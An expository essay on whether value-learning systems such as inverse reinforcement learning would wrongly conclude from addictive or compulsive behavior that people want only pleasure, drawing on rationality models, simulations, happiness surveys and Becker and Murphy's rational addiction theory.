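# Whether addiction and pleasure-seeking behavior would lead value learners to infer hedonism

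## How a machine infers what people want from what they do

Value learning is the attempt to build machines that infer what people want, mostly from what they do, and then act on it. Many people smoke, gamble, overeat or scroll late into the night. Some enjoy these things and would do them again, while others wish they could stop. A machine that assumed everything people do reflects what they want might conclude that they mainly want pleasure. Whether it would, and whether that would be a mistake, depends on how one interprets compulsive behavior, and economists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about that.

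A woman sits down with a novel at nine in the evening, picks up her phone to answer a message, and is still scrolling at half past eleven. A video of her evening would fit two explanations. She may have wanted to scroll, since she could have opened the book at any time but kept choosing the phone. Or she may have wanted to read, but the pull of the next post was stronger than her plan.

Many people fit each description. *About half of Americans say they spend too much time* (Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 9,750 US adults, of whom 53 percent said they spend too much time on their smartphone and 36 percent said the amount is about right. About 45 percent had tried to cut back in the past year, and a quarter of those called their efforts very or extremely successful. In YouGov's *Time Use* (2026), 36 percent of respondents said they generally regret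 about half or more of the time they spend on social media, compared with 9 percent for books and podcasts. But 33 percent regretted none of their social media time, so a machine that applied either description to everyone would be wrong about many people.

### From choices to a reward function

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares) argues for having a machine learn values instead of writing them into its program, because the machine will act as its program dictates, and the program may poorly match what its makers meant. A value learner starts out uncertain about what people want and uses evidence to narrow down the possibilities. Such systems were hypothetical when Sotala (2016) discussed them in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. A related but more modest method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now widely used to train chatbots. In RLHF, people pick the better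 of two answers, and a program fits a scoring rule to their picks.

The classic method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the machine searches for behavior that earns a high total. IRL reverses this. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior, and noted that many different reward functions fit the same behavior.

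Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, lay out the steps. The learner needs a description of the person's situation: the states she can be in, the actions open to her, and the chance that each action leads to each new state. It also needs a prior, meaning some initial spread of credence over possible reward functions R. Each choice a she makes in a state s then shifts that credence:

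P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Every factor after the prior is the probability that someone with reward function R would do what she did. The learner raises its credence in reward functions that make her actions likely and lowers it in the rest. It never observes R itself, so it can predict her behavior very well and still be wrong about her values.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reports Ng and Russell's reason for inferring R instead of copying the behavior, which is that the reward function is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. An assistant that has no phone to scroll can do little with a copy of the woman's behavior, but it can use an estimate of what she wants to work out what to bring about for her, including in situations she has never faced. Inferring R also has greater consequences for her, because an assistant that has concluded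 she values scrolling will, if it works as designed, help her scroll more.

Steinhardt and Evans point out that almost any record of human behavior could serve as data, such as Facebook's logs, which contain trillions of data points. These logs record clicks in detail but include little about what people do away from their phones.

This approach rests on an older idea from economics called revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer. Sotala explains that the idea appeals to economists because it lets them model behavior without knowing the reasons behind people's preferences. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have largely adopted it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82 percent use preferences as a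 stand-in for values, 87 percent use some form of utility maximization, and 79 percent never define "values". They collected the papers by following citations from four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback, so the sample probably overrepresents work based on preferences, but the practice is plainly common.

### The rationality model

To update on a choice, the learner must compute the probability that someone with reward function R would, for example, pick up the phone. This requires an assumption about how people's values lead to their actions. The assumption is called the rationality model, and every IRL algorithm needs one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most algorithms in the literature assume that people act optimally, that they follow a rule called Boltzmann rationality, or that they follow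 a closely related rule that includes some randomness in how people act.

Boltzmann rationality holds that people choose better options more often, though not always. If v(a) is the value of option a, then

P(a) = exp(β · v(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β · v(b)) over every available option b

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what she values more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows toward infinity she comes closer to always choosing the option she values most. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists studies that used the formula to explain how people place bets and attend to advertisements. It also cites a derivation in which the formula describes the best an agent can do when it starts out indifferent and can put only limited effort into finding out which action is good.

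Now put the woman's evenings through it. Suppose that over 100 nights, each with the phone and the book both to hand, she scrolls on 80 and reads on 20. With two options the formula rearranges to

v(scrolling) − v(book) = ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ β

With β = 1, the learner infers that scrolling is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than the book. It treats the 20 nights of reading as random error.

Suppose instead that the learner assumes temptation gives the phone, at the moment of choice, an extra 2 points that don't reflect how much she values scrolling. Economists might explain this bonus by hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give outsized weight to whatever is available right now. The learner then solves v(scrolling) + 2 − v(book) = 1.39 and finds that she values the book 0.61 points more than scrolling. Both versions predict 80 nights of scrolling in 100, so they fit the record equally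 well, but they rank the two activities in opposite order.

Adjusting β could not have led the learner to infer that she values the book more than scrolling. The gap in favor of scrolling shrinks to 0.69 when β is 2 and grows to 2.77 when β is 0.5, but it never crosses zero, because β governs only how noisy her choices are, and noise favors neither option. Temptation favors scrolling, and in this example the learner would infer that she values the book more if temptation exceeded 1.39 points. More nights of the same sort would not help the learner estimate the temptation, since only the sum of value and temptation enters the formula. A formal proof extends this difficulty to behavior in general.

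How a learner treats error therefore matters a great deal. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) warned that a learner that mistakes systematic error for random noise may infer that someone does not want something when a bias keeps her from choosing it. They noted that a model might predict the behavior of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit without identifying what that person values. Misjudging the amount of random noise also does harm, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is especially harmful to reward inference.

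Researchers have begun to build richer models of human rationality. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out that RLHF normally holds β fixed, which treats all human error as uniform noise. They use a language model to judge how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lower β for choices that probably do. Models trained this way picked the unbiased answer more often, even when biased choices outnumbered sound ones three to one in the training data.

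Applied to the 100 nights, their method could reverse the result. If the judge gave each night of scrolling less than a quarter of the β it gave each night of reading, the 20 nights of reading would outweigh the 80 of scrolling. But the result would then depend on the judge's β values, and someone would have to check whether those were right. Horter and colleagues could check their judge because their test questions had correct answers, such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The choice between scrolling and reading has no such answer to check the judge against.

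*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes another approach and studies language models rather than people. It estimates preferences together with several sources of imperfect choice, including short planning horizons, occasional lapses and a bias toward repeating the previous action. The repetition bias is a number added to the score of whatever the agent did last, so it is similar in form to the 2 points of temptation. But it is easier to estimate because the bonus moves between options as the agent's last action changes, so the learner can compare the same option with and without it. The learner can't make that comparison for a temptation that always attaches to the phone.

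### What it would mean to infer hedonism

So far the learner has only compared a phone with a book, and it has inferred nothing about pleasure. Inferring hedonism from that comparison takes several more steps, and the word "hedonism" covers two claims that are easy to confuse.

Psychological hedonism is the claim that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. Ethical hedonism is the claim that only pleasure makes a life go well and only pain makes it go badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* notes that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, asserted both within the first two sentences of his best-known book. But a person can hold either view without the other. Someone could believe that people pursue only pleasure and think that is a pity, or believe that pleasure is the only good and notice that people keep sacrificing it for status.

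A value learner's evidence is about what people pursue, so it bears on psychological hedonism, the claim that people want only pleasure. But if a machine built to give people whatever they want inferred that this claim was true, it would try to supply pleasure. In practice, it would act like an ethical hedonist without having evaluated whether pleasure is the only good.

The word "ultimately" limits the definition to basic desires, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as desires a person has independently of any thought about what else they might bring. A psychological hedonist can therefore accept that people want esteem, knowledge and clean kitchens, as long as they want these because they expect pleasure from them.

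The most modest conclusion a learner might draw from a long record of compulsive behavior is that people value these particular acts, such as scrolling, smoking, or playing the slots. In many IRL systems, as *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) sets out, the reward function is a set of weights on features of each state. A learner with one feature for "on the phone" and another for "reading" can assign a large weight to the phone without inferring why the person uses it.

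*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that a utility function can represent that someone values one thing more than another, but not that she values it for the sake of something else. In the paper's example, Miriam gets a flu shot only because she wants to avoid the flu, but a standard IRL system may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. A learner that made the same mistake about scrolling would promote scrolling as something people value in itself, without inferring that they value pleasure.

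To conclude that pleasure is one of the things people value, the learner must be able to represent something that scrolling, cigarettes and slot machines have in common. Sotala suggests that minds form such categories from experience of reward, and that human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has previously received rewards. Sotala cites a partial precedent, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games and internally placed game states close together when they were worth about the same, even if they looked nothing alike on the screen. This makes it plausible that a learning system could group a cigarette with a slot machine. But the program grouped states by expected score, and a learner could have a category for things people reliably go back to without having one for pleasant things.

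A learner could also find common features other than pleasure. In the Pew survey, 73 percent of adults said their smartphone helps them stay informed, and 51 percent said it helps them feel connected to others. Only 18 percent said it helps their mood, while 22 percent said it hurts their mood. A learner with access to those answers would have little reason to conclude that pleasure is what draws people to their phones.

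If a value learner inferred that pleasure is one motive among several, its conclusion would fit the weak thesis that desires for pleasure and against pain often influence what people do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this thesis as generally considered true and not especially useful.

The conclusion that people value *only* pleasure is much more demanding. In terms of feature weights, pleasure and pain must carry all the weight, and every other feature must drop to zero once the learner has accounted for them. De Font-Reaulx offers a formula that makes the structure visible. The value of an outcome o is

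V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the other outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is what the outcome o is worth to the person in itself, and Impact(o, x) is how much value o adds by making x more or less likely. In these terms, psychological hedonism claims that r is zero for everything except pleasure and pain. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume on a man who exercises for his health, wants health because sickness hurts, and can give no further reason for hating pain. But Hume was not a hedonist about motivation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people also desire things other than their own pleasure, including fame, power, vengeance and the happiness of others.

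A learner might infer hedonism because it is a simple hypothesis. De Font-Reaulx remarks that if people valued things exactly in proportion to how pleasant or painful they are, predicting what they value would be relatively easy, and learning algorithms often favor simple hypotheses. Philosophers have also defended hedonism on the grounds that it can explain every action with one motive, which is simpler than using many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that rival theories can claim the same advantage, since someone determined to explain every action by survival or self-improvement can generally do so.

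A hedonist can explain a soldier's choice to die painfully for her comrades by saying she expected a moment of pleasure in the sacrifice. If every choice is explained this way, no evidence can count against hedonism. A value learner can make the same mistake. If it estimates how pleasant something is from how often people choose it, "people want only pleasure" will fit any record of behavior, even one full of tax returns and hospital visits. The claim becomes testable once the learner measures pleasure some other way, but then it has to hold in all of these cases. A record of a woman scrolling for eighty nights can't establish it, because the record doesn't show what she does for her children or her job.

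There are four positions on how a learner should interpret the 80 nights. The first is that addicts choose what they prefer, like everyone else, so the estimate of 1.39 is correct. The second is that compulsive behavior is a regular kind of error, which a good enough rationality model can correct for. Skeptics reply that behavior alone can never determine how large the correction should be. The fourth position is that the woman's true preference is the one she endorses after calm and informed reflection.

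The disagreement is sharpest on four topics. Neuroscientists have asked whether compulsive behavior aims at pleasure at all. Economists argue over whether people who lock away their phones or ban themselves from casinos are showing what they really want. The third topic is whether someone drawn to a substitute, such as sweetness without nourishment, wants the substitute or the thing it imitates. The fourth is the track record of recommender systems and chatbots that companies have already trained on engagement, meaning the clicks and hours people give them.

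## The prediction that a learner would conclude people want pleasure

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can explain a bad choice only as a random error. That works when people's errors are random, because the errors average out over a long record. But temptation pushes a person toward their phone every night it is there, so more nights of data contain more of the same error.

For the woman with the phone and the novel, the learner estimates 1.39 points in favor of scrolling, based on 80 nights of scrolling and 20 of reading. The standard error is the square root of 1/80 + 1/20, or 0.25, so the learner can be fairly sure the true figure lies between 0.9 and 1.9. But if temptation added 2 points, the true figure is −0.61, eight standard errors below the estimate. If she keeps the same habits for 10,000 nights, the standard error shrinks to 0.025, but the estimate stays at 1.39, which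 is still 2 points too high and now 80 standard errors from the truth.

Watching 100 women for 100 nights each would be no better if phones tempt all of them, because combining data from different people helps only when their biases differ in direction.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, put the problem in general terms. Let f be the learner's rationality model, and let g be the way people really turn their values into behavior. Someone whose true reward function is R* behaves as g(R*). The learner settles on a reward function R′ that would produce the same behavior under its own model:

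f(R′) = g(R*)

With unlimited data, the learner would know g(R*) exactly, but the equation doesn't require R′ to resemble R* unless f resembles g. Even a close resemblance may not be enough. Skalse and Abate found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their measure of error treats two reward functions as equivalent only if they rank every possible course of behavior in the same order, so a reward function with nearly correct numbers still counts as wrong if it ranks the phone above the book. But the result concerns what a learner can guarantee, and some mild mistakes will do little harm.

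More observation can also make a learner confident in a wrong conclusion and then return it to about where it started. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman named Alice who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. In their setup, a fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After six days of delay, a learner that assumed rational choice plus random noise was very confident that Alice didn't care about the task. When she finished it on the ninth day, the estimate jumped back to roughly its starting point, because the learner could only explain the whole sequence by treating her as very erratic. A learner that allowed for present bias never became confident that she didn't care. Alice's deadline exposed the first learner's mistake, but someone who smokes or scrolls may never face a deadline that would do the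 same.

### Donuts and kale

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, tested what a learner infers from people who struggle with temptation. The people were simulations with two reward functions each, modeled on the popular division of the mind into a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2. System 1 assigns 1 to a donut and 0 to a kale smoothie. System 2 has a diet to keep, and assigns −1 to the donut and 1 to the kale. System 2 makes the decision, but overruling system 1 has a cost:

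cost of choosing a = ψ × (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

Here r₁ is system 1's reward function, a* is the option with the highest r₁, and ψ sets how hard self-control is. Eating the donut takes no self-control and scores −1. Drinking the kale scores 1 − ψ, so the person picks it over the donut only if ψ is 2 or less.

The choice also depends on how far away the donut is, because the two systems discount the future at different rates. Peysakhovich set the discount factor at 0.6 per step for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2. A donut one step away therefore keeps 60 percent of its value to system 1, while the diet keeps 99 percent of its value to system 2. The person chooses kale when ψ is below a threshold, which rises from 2 to 2 × 0.99 ÷ 0.6, or 3.3, at one step and to about 5.4 at two. Peysakhovich set ψ at 5, so by this arithmetic she would eat a donut that was in front of her or one step away, but would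 choose kale if she could decide two steps ahead.

In the experiment, two snacks sat on a grid, and a simulated person moved one square at a time in any of four directions until she reached one of them. System 1 alone would have gone for the donut, and system 2 alone would have taken the shortest path to the kale. Starting from the corner, the person walked to the kale by a detour that kept her away from the donut. The width of the detour depended on how Peysakhovich calculated the cost of self-control. In a "sophisticated" version, the cost reflected what she would actually do at later steps, and she passed one square from the donut. In a "naive" version, the cost assumed that she would follow system 1 from the next step on, and she stayed much farther away.

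Peysakhovich then sampled 50 slightly noisy walks from every starting square for each version, enough data that a small sample could not explain a learner's errors. Three learners, each given the true discount rates, estimated the rewards from these walks. One assumed rational choice, one assumed the naive dual-system model and one assumed the sophisticated model.

The rational learner inferred that both kinds of people like donuts. People who started close to the donut ate it, and a learner that didn't model temptation could explain this only by assigning the donut a positive reward. If an assistant relied on this learner to decide whether to give the person a donut or nothing, it would give her the donut.

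When each dual-system learner observed the kind of people it assumed, it inferred that only system 1 favors donuts. The sophisticated learner also got the order of preferences right when it observed naive people, but the naive learner made the same mistake as the rational learner when it observed sophisticated people. So adding a theory of temptation helped only if the theory was accurate enough, and these two theories differed only in what they assumed about future self-control.

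All of this depends on Peysakhovich's explicit assumption that system 2's reward function is the person's true one, which the simulation can't test. Adding the two reward functions with equal weight gives the donut a value of 0, the same as eating nothing, and any extra weight on system 1 makes it positive. Someone who thinks that enjoying donuts is as much a part of a person as her diet could say that the rational learner was roughly right.

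Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, later simulated choosers with many more biases, including short-sightedness, over-optimism, loss aversion and the belief that they controlled chance events. A learner that treated these choosers as merely noisy often gave the true reward function less probability after watching them than before. In one case, a short-sighted chooser headed for a small reward nearby because she didn't look far enough ahead to see a large one, and the learner concluded that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one. A learner might similarly overestimate how much a smoker values a cigarette.

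Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can help a learner that models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about what they valued. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would run off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preferences. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias, even without its exact strength, did better than one that assumed random noise. The rational learner's problem is therefore its assumption about people, and compulsive behavior may be quite informative to a learner with a better assumption.

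### From donuts to pleasure

None of these learners inferred anything about pleasure. The rational learner in the donut experiment estimated two rewards, one for each snack, and concluded that people like donuts.

The learner would come closer to hedonism if the experiment also gave it a feature for how pleasant each thing is in the moment, and showed it people with cigarettes, slot machines and phones as well as donuts. One positive weight on that feature could then explain behavior that would otherwise require a separate weight for each product, and a preference for simple hypotheses would favor the single weight. Temptation would make that weight too large. If people are tempted mostly by things that are pleasant right away, the resulting error will fall mostly on the pleasure feature instead of spreading evenly as random noise would. This is the best argument for the prediction, but it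 assumes that the pull of these products matches their pleasantness, which neuroscientists dispute.

But a learner could give pleasure a large weight without concluding that people want nothing else, and a learner that treats behavior as direct evidence of what people value will also see them do many unpleasant things. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that assumes she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. The same mistake that leads a learner to overestimate how much people value donuts would lead it to overestimate how much office workers value spreadsheets.

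A learner that scored activities by how they feel at the time would have no good explanation for why people do chores. Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues (2016), in *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities*, used a smartphone app to follow the moods and activities of more than 28,000 people for an average of 27 days. They started from the view, quoted in Pacific Standard's *So You're in a Good Mood*, that the principle of seeking pleasure and avoiding pain, "without further specification, does not explain much of people's everyday behavior". People tended to seek out mood-lifting activities when they felt bad and to take on unpleasant but useful ones when they felt good. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Good Mood Is a Good Motivator*, someone who feels upbeat on a Sunday morning is about 30 percent more likely to clean the apartment that afternoon than someone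 who feels particularly unhappy. A hedonist can accept this, since people may clean today to enjoy a clean apartment tomorrow.

Mountaineering is harder to explain by later enjoyment, because some climbers die before they can have any. *Because It Is There* (Loewenstein, 1999) presented it as a challenge to economists' theory of utility. According to a summary by the trade site Greenbook, climbers put up with cold, hunger, exhaustion, frostbite, altitude sickness and a very high death rate. Loewenstein, also a climber, told the APS Observer's *Mountainous Memoirs* that he stopped when he had children and could no longer tolerate the risk. The University of Mississippi's *Why Some Adventurers Chase Danger to Find Meaning* (2025) describes a study that found climbers get their deepest fulfillment from preparation, teamwork and managing risk well, rather than from the rush of danger. This counts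 against the idea that they climb for thrills, but less clearly against hedonism, because fulfillment may itself be a pleasure.

Caring for children and other people raises the same difficulty. *Doing well-being* describes research in which people reported what they were doing and rated how they felt about it. Drinking and partying were typical pleasure activities, while care-giving and volunteering were typical meaning activities. *Have a good day!* cites a study in which people mostly gave either pleasure or a motive such as meaning as their reason for an activity, but not both. People therefore distinguish the two when asked, but a video of a father getting up at three in the morning would not show the distinction, so a learner working from video would have to get it from another source.

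### Whether people choose what they expect to make them happier

The most direct test is to ask people what they would choose and, separately, which option they think would make them happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, did this with 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. Each group answered some of the survey's 13 hypothetical choices. One was between a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed about six.

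On average, people's choices matched their predictions about happiness 83 percent of the time, which supports hedonism. If the remaining 17 percent were mistakes, they should fall about equally in both directions. They did for a choice between an apple and an orange, but for bigger choices, more went in one direction than the other. The figures below are for the Cornell students and exclude those who expected no difference in happiness.

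| Choice | Chose what they expected to make them happier | Main exception | Opposite exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% chose the orange | 2% |
| Visit family or save the airfare | 83% | 12% saved the money | 5% |
| More sleep or more pay | 75% | 23% took the pay | 1% |
| Selective college or more sociable one | 75% | 22% took the selective college | 3% |
| Follow a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% took the practical career | 3% |

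More than a third of the students said they would take the practical career even though they expected the other path to make them happier. In all seven choices between money and something else, people favored the money more when choosing than when predicting what would make them happy.

The survey gave mixed results on duty, which philosophers often cite against hedonism. When the Denver patients chose between a concert and a duty, most chose the duty and also expected it to make them happier. Among the rest, more people chose the concert despite expecting the duty to make them happier (12 percent) than chose the duty despite expecting the concert to make them happier (7 percent). The Cornell students, who chose between a concert and a birthday, showed the opposite pattern. Fifteen percent chose the birthday despite expecting the concert to make them happier, and 7 percent did the reverse.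 These duties are mild, and the survey did not test large sacrifices such as dying for a comrade.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of life, and then estimated how much each part influenced their choices. This is close to what an IRL system does when it fits weights to features. A one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a 0.46-point rise in how strongly students favored an option. The next largest weights were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the happiness of one's family, and 0.06 for social status. Happiness was by far the best single predictor, but the researchers firmly rejected the hypothesis that all the other weights were zero.

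Only 7 percent of the students said that any such reversals were errors, though 23 percent thought they would regret them. Weak will doesn't account for the reversals either. Benjamin and colleagues asked some respondents what they would *want* themselves to choose, and this differed from their actual answer in 28 percent of cases. When the researchers dropped those cases, the other considerations still mattered.

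The numbers should be discounted a little, partly because the choices were hypothetical. Asking the same person both questions also seems to have encouraged some people to give different answers, since the average gap between choice and predicted happiness fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points when separate groups answered each question. "Happiness" in a survey also isn't quite pleasure. But in Denver, choices matched predictions about life satisfaction (11 percent reversals) better than predictions about feeling happy in a typical week (17 percent). If anything, this suggests that a narrower measure of pleasure would fit people's choices less well.

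*Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 4,000 people in the UK and the US on how they would trade happiness against physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people were more likely to choose healthy ones. A learner that assigned everyone the same weight on happiness would get many people's preferences wrong.

### The reply that these acts bring another kind of pleasure

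A hedonist can say that the student who takes the practical career wants a pleasure that the survey question missed. Perhaps she looks forward to her parents' pride, or to relief from worrying about rent. The climber gets satisfaction from doing something hard well, and the father would feel terrible if he stayed in bed.

The evidence counts against one form of this reply, that students were giving up happiness now for more of it later. If they were, exceptions should have been less common when the question asked about happiness over life as a whole instead of in the few minutes after choosing, but the average was 22 percent with either wording. The hedonist could still say that students predict their feelings badly, but psychological hedonism is a claim about what people aim at, so how they expect to feel matters more than how they will actually feel.

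The other form of the reply treats whatever satisfaction goes with an act as the pleasure that motivated it, so no choice can count as evidence against the reply. It also doesn't simplify the learner's task. To predict who will take the practical career, the learner still has to know how much each student cares about status, purpose and family, because those now determine what pleases her. It needs the same list of weights as before, and grouping them all under pleasure would matter only once the learner acted. If it took pleasure to be the goal, rather than the climb itself, it might look for an easier way to produce the climber's satisfaction than getting her up the mountain.

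### Which records would lead to which conclusion

A learner that assumes near-rational choice and sees only a record of compulsive behavior would confidently conclude that people value donuts, cigarettes and scrolling. More data of the same sort would make it more confident. It would have no grounds to conclude anything about pleasure, because the record has no measure of pleasure apart from the choices themselves.

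Adding such a measure, for example people's own ratings of how happy each option would make them, would let the learner conclude that pleasure is among the things they value. How close it came to hedonism would then depend on how much was at stake in the choices it was trained on. When students chose between an apple and an orange, expected happiness alone explained 56 percent of the variation in their choices, and the eleven other considerations together added only 2 percentage points. A learner trained on choices like that might reasonably drop everything but pleasure, and the logs of a video app or a snack company consist mostly of similarly small choices. When the choice was between a passion and a practical career, expected happiness explained 24 percent of the variation and the other considerations added 13 points.

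## The view that addicts choose what they prefer

Peysakhovich's rational learner was wrong about donuts only if each person's true preferences were the ones she had when dieting, and some economists would reject that assumption. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts have stable preferences, look ahead, and follow a consistent plan to get the most satisfaction over time. Their examples of addictions included work, music, television and religion as well as alcohol, cocaine and cigarettes.

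If they are right, a learner doesn't need to correct for temptation in the woman's 80 nights of scrolling, and the estimate of 1.39 points can stand. Their theory would also give the learner a richer model of rationality than the Boltzmann model, because it explains how past choices affect present ones.

### The stock of past consumption

Satisfaction at any moment, in Becker and Murphy's model, depends on three things:

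u(c, y, S)

Here c is how much of the addictive good a person consumes now, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that sums up her past consumption of the addictive good. The stock grows as she consumes and fades with time:

change in S per year = c − δS

The number δ is the rate at which the stock fades. If δ is 0.3, a smoker with a stock of 10 loses 3 units a year, so she has to smoke 3 units a year to keep it at 10. In Becker and Murphy's model, she can also spend money to make the stock fade faster.

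She chooses her consumption to maximize the total of u over her life, with later years discounted at the rate σ. At σ = 0.05, satisfaction a year from now counts for about 95 percent of satisfaction today, and at σ = 1, about 37 percent.

A rational smoker therefore compares the satisfaction from a cigarette with what Becker and Murphy call its full price, which is the shop price plus the money value of the harm that a larger stock will do to her later satisfaction and earnings. For a good habit such as jogging, the future benefits of a larger stock are subtracted from the price.

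Suppose that before she ever smoked, an evening with cigarettes was worth 11 to her and an evening without them was worth 10. After ten years of smoking, those values are 7 and 3. The fall from 11 to 7 is tolerance, meaning that the same amount satisfies her less. But smoking now improves her evening by 4 instead of 1, so she has more reason to light up than before, even though she is worse off whether or not she smokes.

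This growing difference tends to produce reinforcement, in which smoking more now leads a person to smoke more later. It doesn't guarantee it, because the full price of a cigarette can also rise as the stock grows. Becker and Murphy showed that reinforcement wins when

(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

The term α_cS measures how much each extra unit of stock adds to the value of consuming a little more. The term α_SS measures how the stock's own effect changes as the stock grows. This term is negative, so for a harmful good each extra unit of stock does more damage than the last. Impatience (σ) and fast fading (δ) both make reinforcement more likely, because an impatient person gives future damage less weight and a stock that fades quickly does damage for less time.

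If δ = 0.3 and α_SS = −1, the bracket is 0.65 for a patient person with σ = 0.05, so α_cS must exceed 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.54. For an impatient person with σ = 1, the bracket is 1.6, and α_cS must exceed only 0.625. If both have an α_cS of 1, cigarettes are potentially addictive only for the impatient person.

Becker and Murphy set no upper limit on σ, the rate at which a person discounts the future. Even someone who ignored the future entirely would count as rational by their definition, and they asked whether she should be called that. They suggested a high σ need not reflect short-sightedness, because someone with few years left to live has good reason to care less about distant harm. This may explain why an 80-year-old keeps smoking, but it is less useful for explaining why a 20-year-old starts.

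### Why strong addictions end abruptly

Suppose a smoker's best plan is to smoke 0.5 × S − 2 units a year, with δ still at 0.3. At a stock of 10, she smokes 3 units and 3 units fade, so her stock stays the same. At a stock of 12, she smokes 4 units while 3.6 fade, so the stock grows and she smokes more the next year. At a stock of 8, she smokes 2 units while 2.4 fade, so the stock shrinks and she moves toward quitting. The stock of 10 is an unstable steady state because, after any small change, the stock keeps moving away from 10.

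Becker and Murphy used unstable steady states to explain how a temporary event can leave someone with a lasting addiction. If a few bad months during a divorce push our smoker's stock from 8 to 12, her best plan is to keep smoking even after the stress ends, although she would have stopped without the divorce. Their own example was soldiers who took up heroin in Vietnam. Most of the addicted veterans ended their drug addictions after coming home, but many did not, and others switched to alcohol.

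In the straight-line example the stock would grow forever. Becker and Murphy expected the stock's effect on consumption to weaken at high levels, so that consumption settles at a second, stable steady state. Most people then consume either almost nothing or a lot. Becker and Murphy thought cigarettes and cocaine fit this pattern well and alcohol less well, presumably because many drinkers never become addicted.

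The more a smoker expects to smoke next year, the more cigarettes are worth to her now. In the strongest addictions, this link makes smoking heavily and not smoking at all both better plans than smoking moderately. Someone near the dividing line between those two plans who decides to quit will therefore go "cold turkey", accepting a large loss now for a larger gain later. Becker and Murphy concluded that one doesn't need to assume weak will to explain why people quit this way.

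Becker and Murphy also suggested that smokers who keep trying and failing to quit may be looking for a less painful way to do it. For example, a smoker might try a clinic after chewing gum doesn't work. They compared smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act once the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term drawbacks. The comparison is a little strained, since marrying also requires another person's agreement.

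### Milk, eggs and cigarettes

The theory predicts that smokers who expect cigarettes to become expensive next year will cut back this year, because smoking now is worth more to people who will also smoke later. Simpler theories of habit predict that smokers won't cut back until the price rises.

Becker and Murphy's early evidence was about health warnings rather than prices. The US Surgeon General reported on the dangers of smoking in 1964, and by 1975 the new information had reduced cigarette consumption per person by an estimated 34 percent. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over roughly the same period, although the worst of the harm was decades away for them. This is good evidence that many smokers care about the future. But Becker and Murphy accepted that the people who kept smoking might have been more short-sighted, and their behavior would be the hardest for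 a value learner to interpret.

Becker, Grossman and Murphy tested the price prediction in 1994, using cigarette sales and prices in US states from 1955 to 1985. They asked whether this year's sales depended on next year's sales as well as last year's, and used next year's prices to isolate the effect of future smoking. They found that future prices affected current sales, and many later studies of cigarettes and other substances had similar results.

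Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, ran the standard test on goods that nobody considers addictive. Milk, eggs and oranges all tested as addictive, and in the study's Canadian data, milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

But people's consumption of most things changes slowly. A country that drinks a lot of milk this year probably drank a lot last year and will drink a lot next year, so this year's figure correlates with the figures for the years before and after, whether or not anyone is planning ahead. Auld and Grootendorst simulated data and found that the test tends to give false positives when consumption is steady from year to year, or when even a small part of the variation in prices is a response to demand. They concluded that data of this kind often cannot distinguish rational addiction from persistent consumption.

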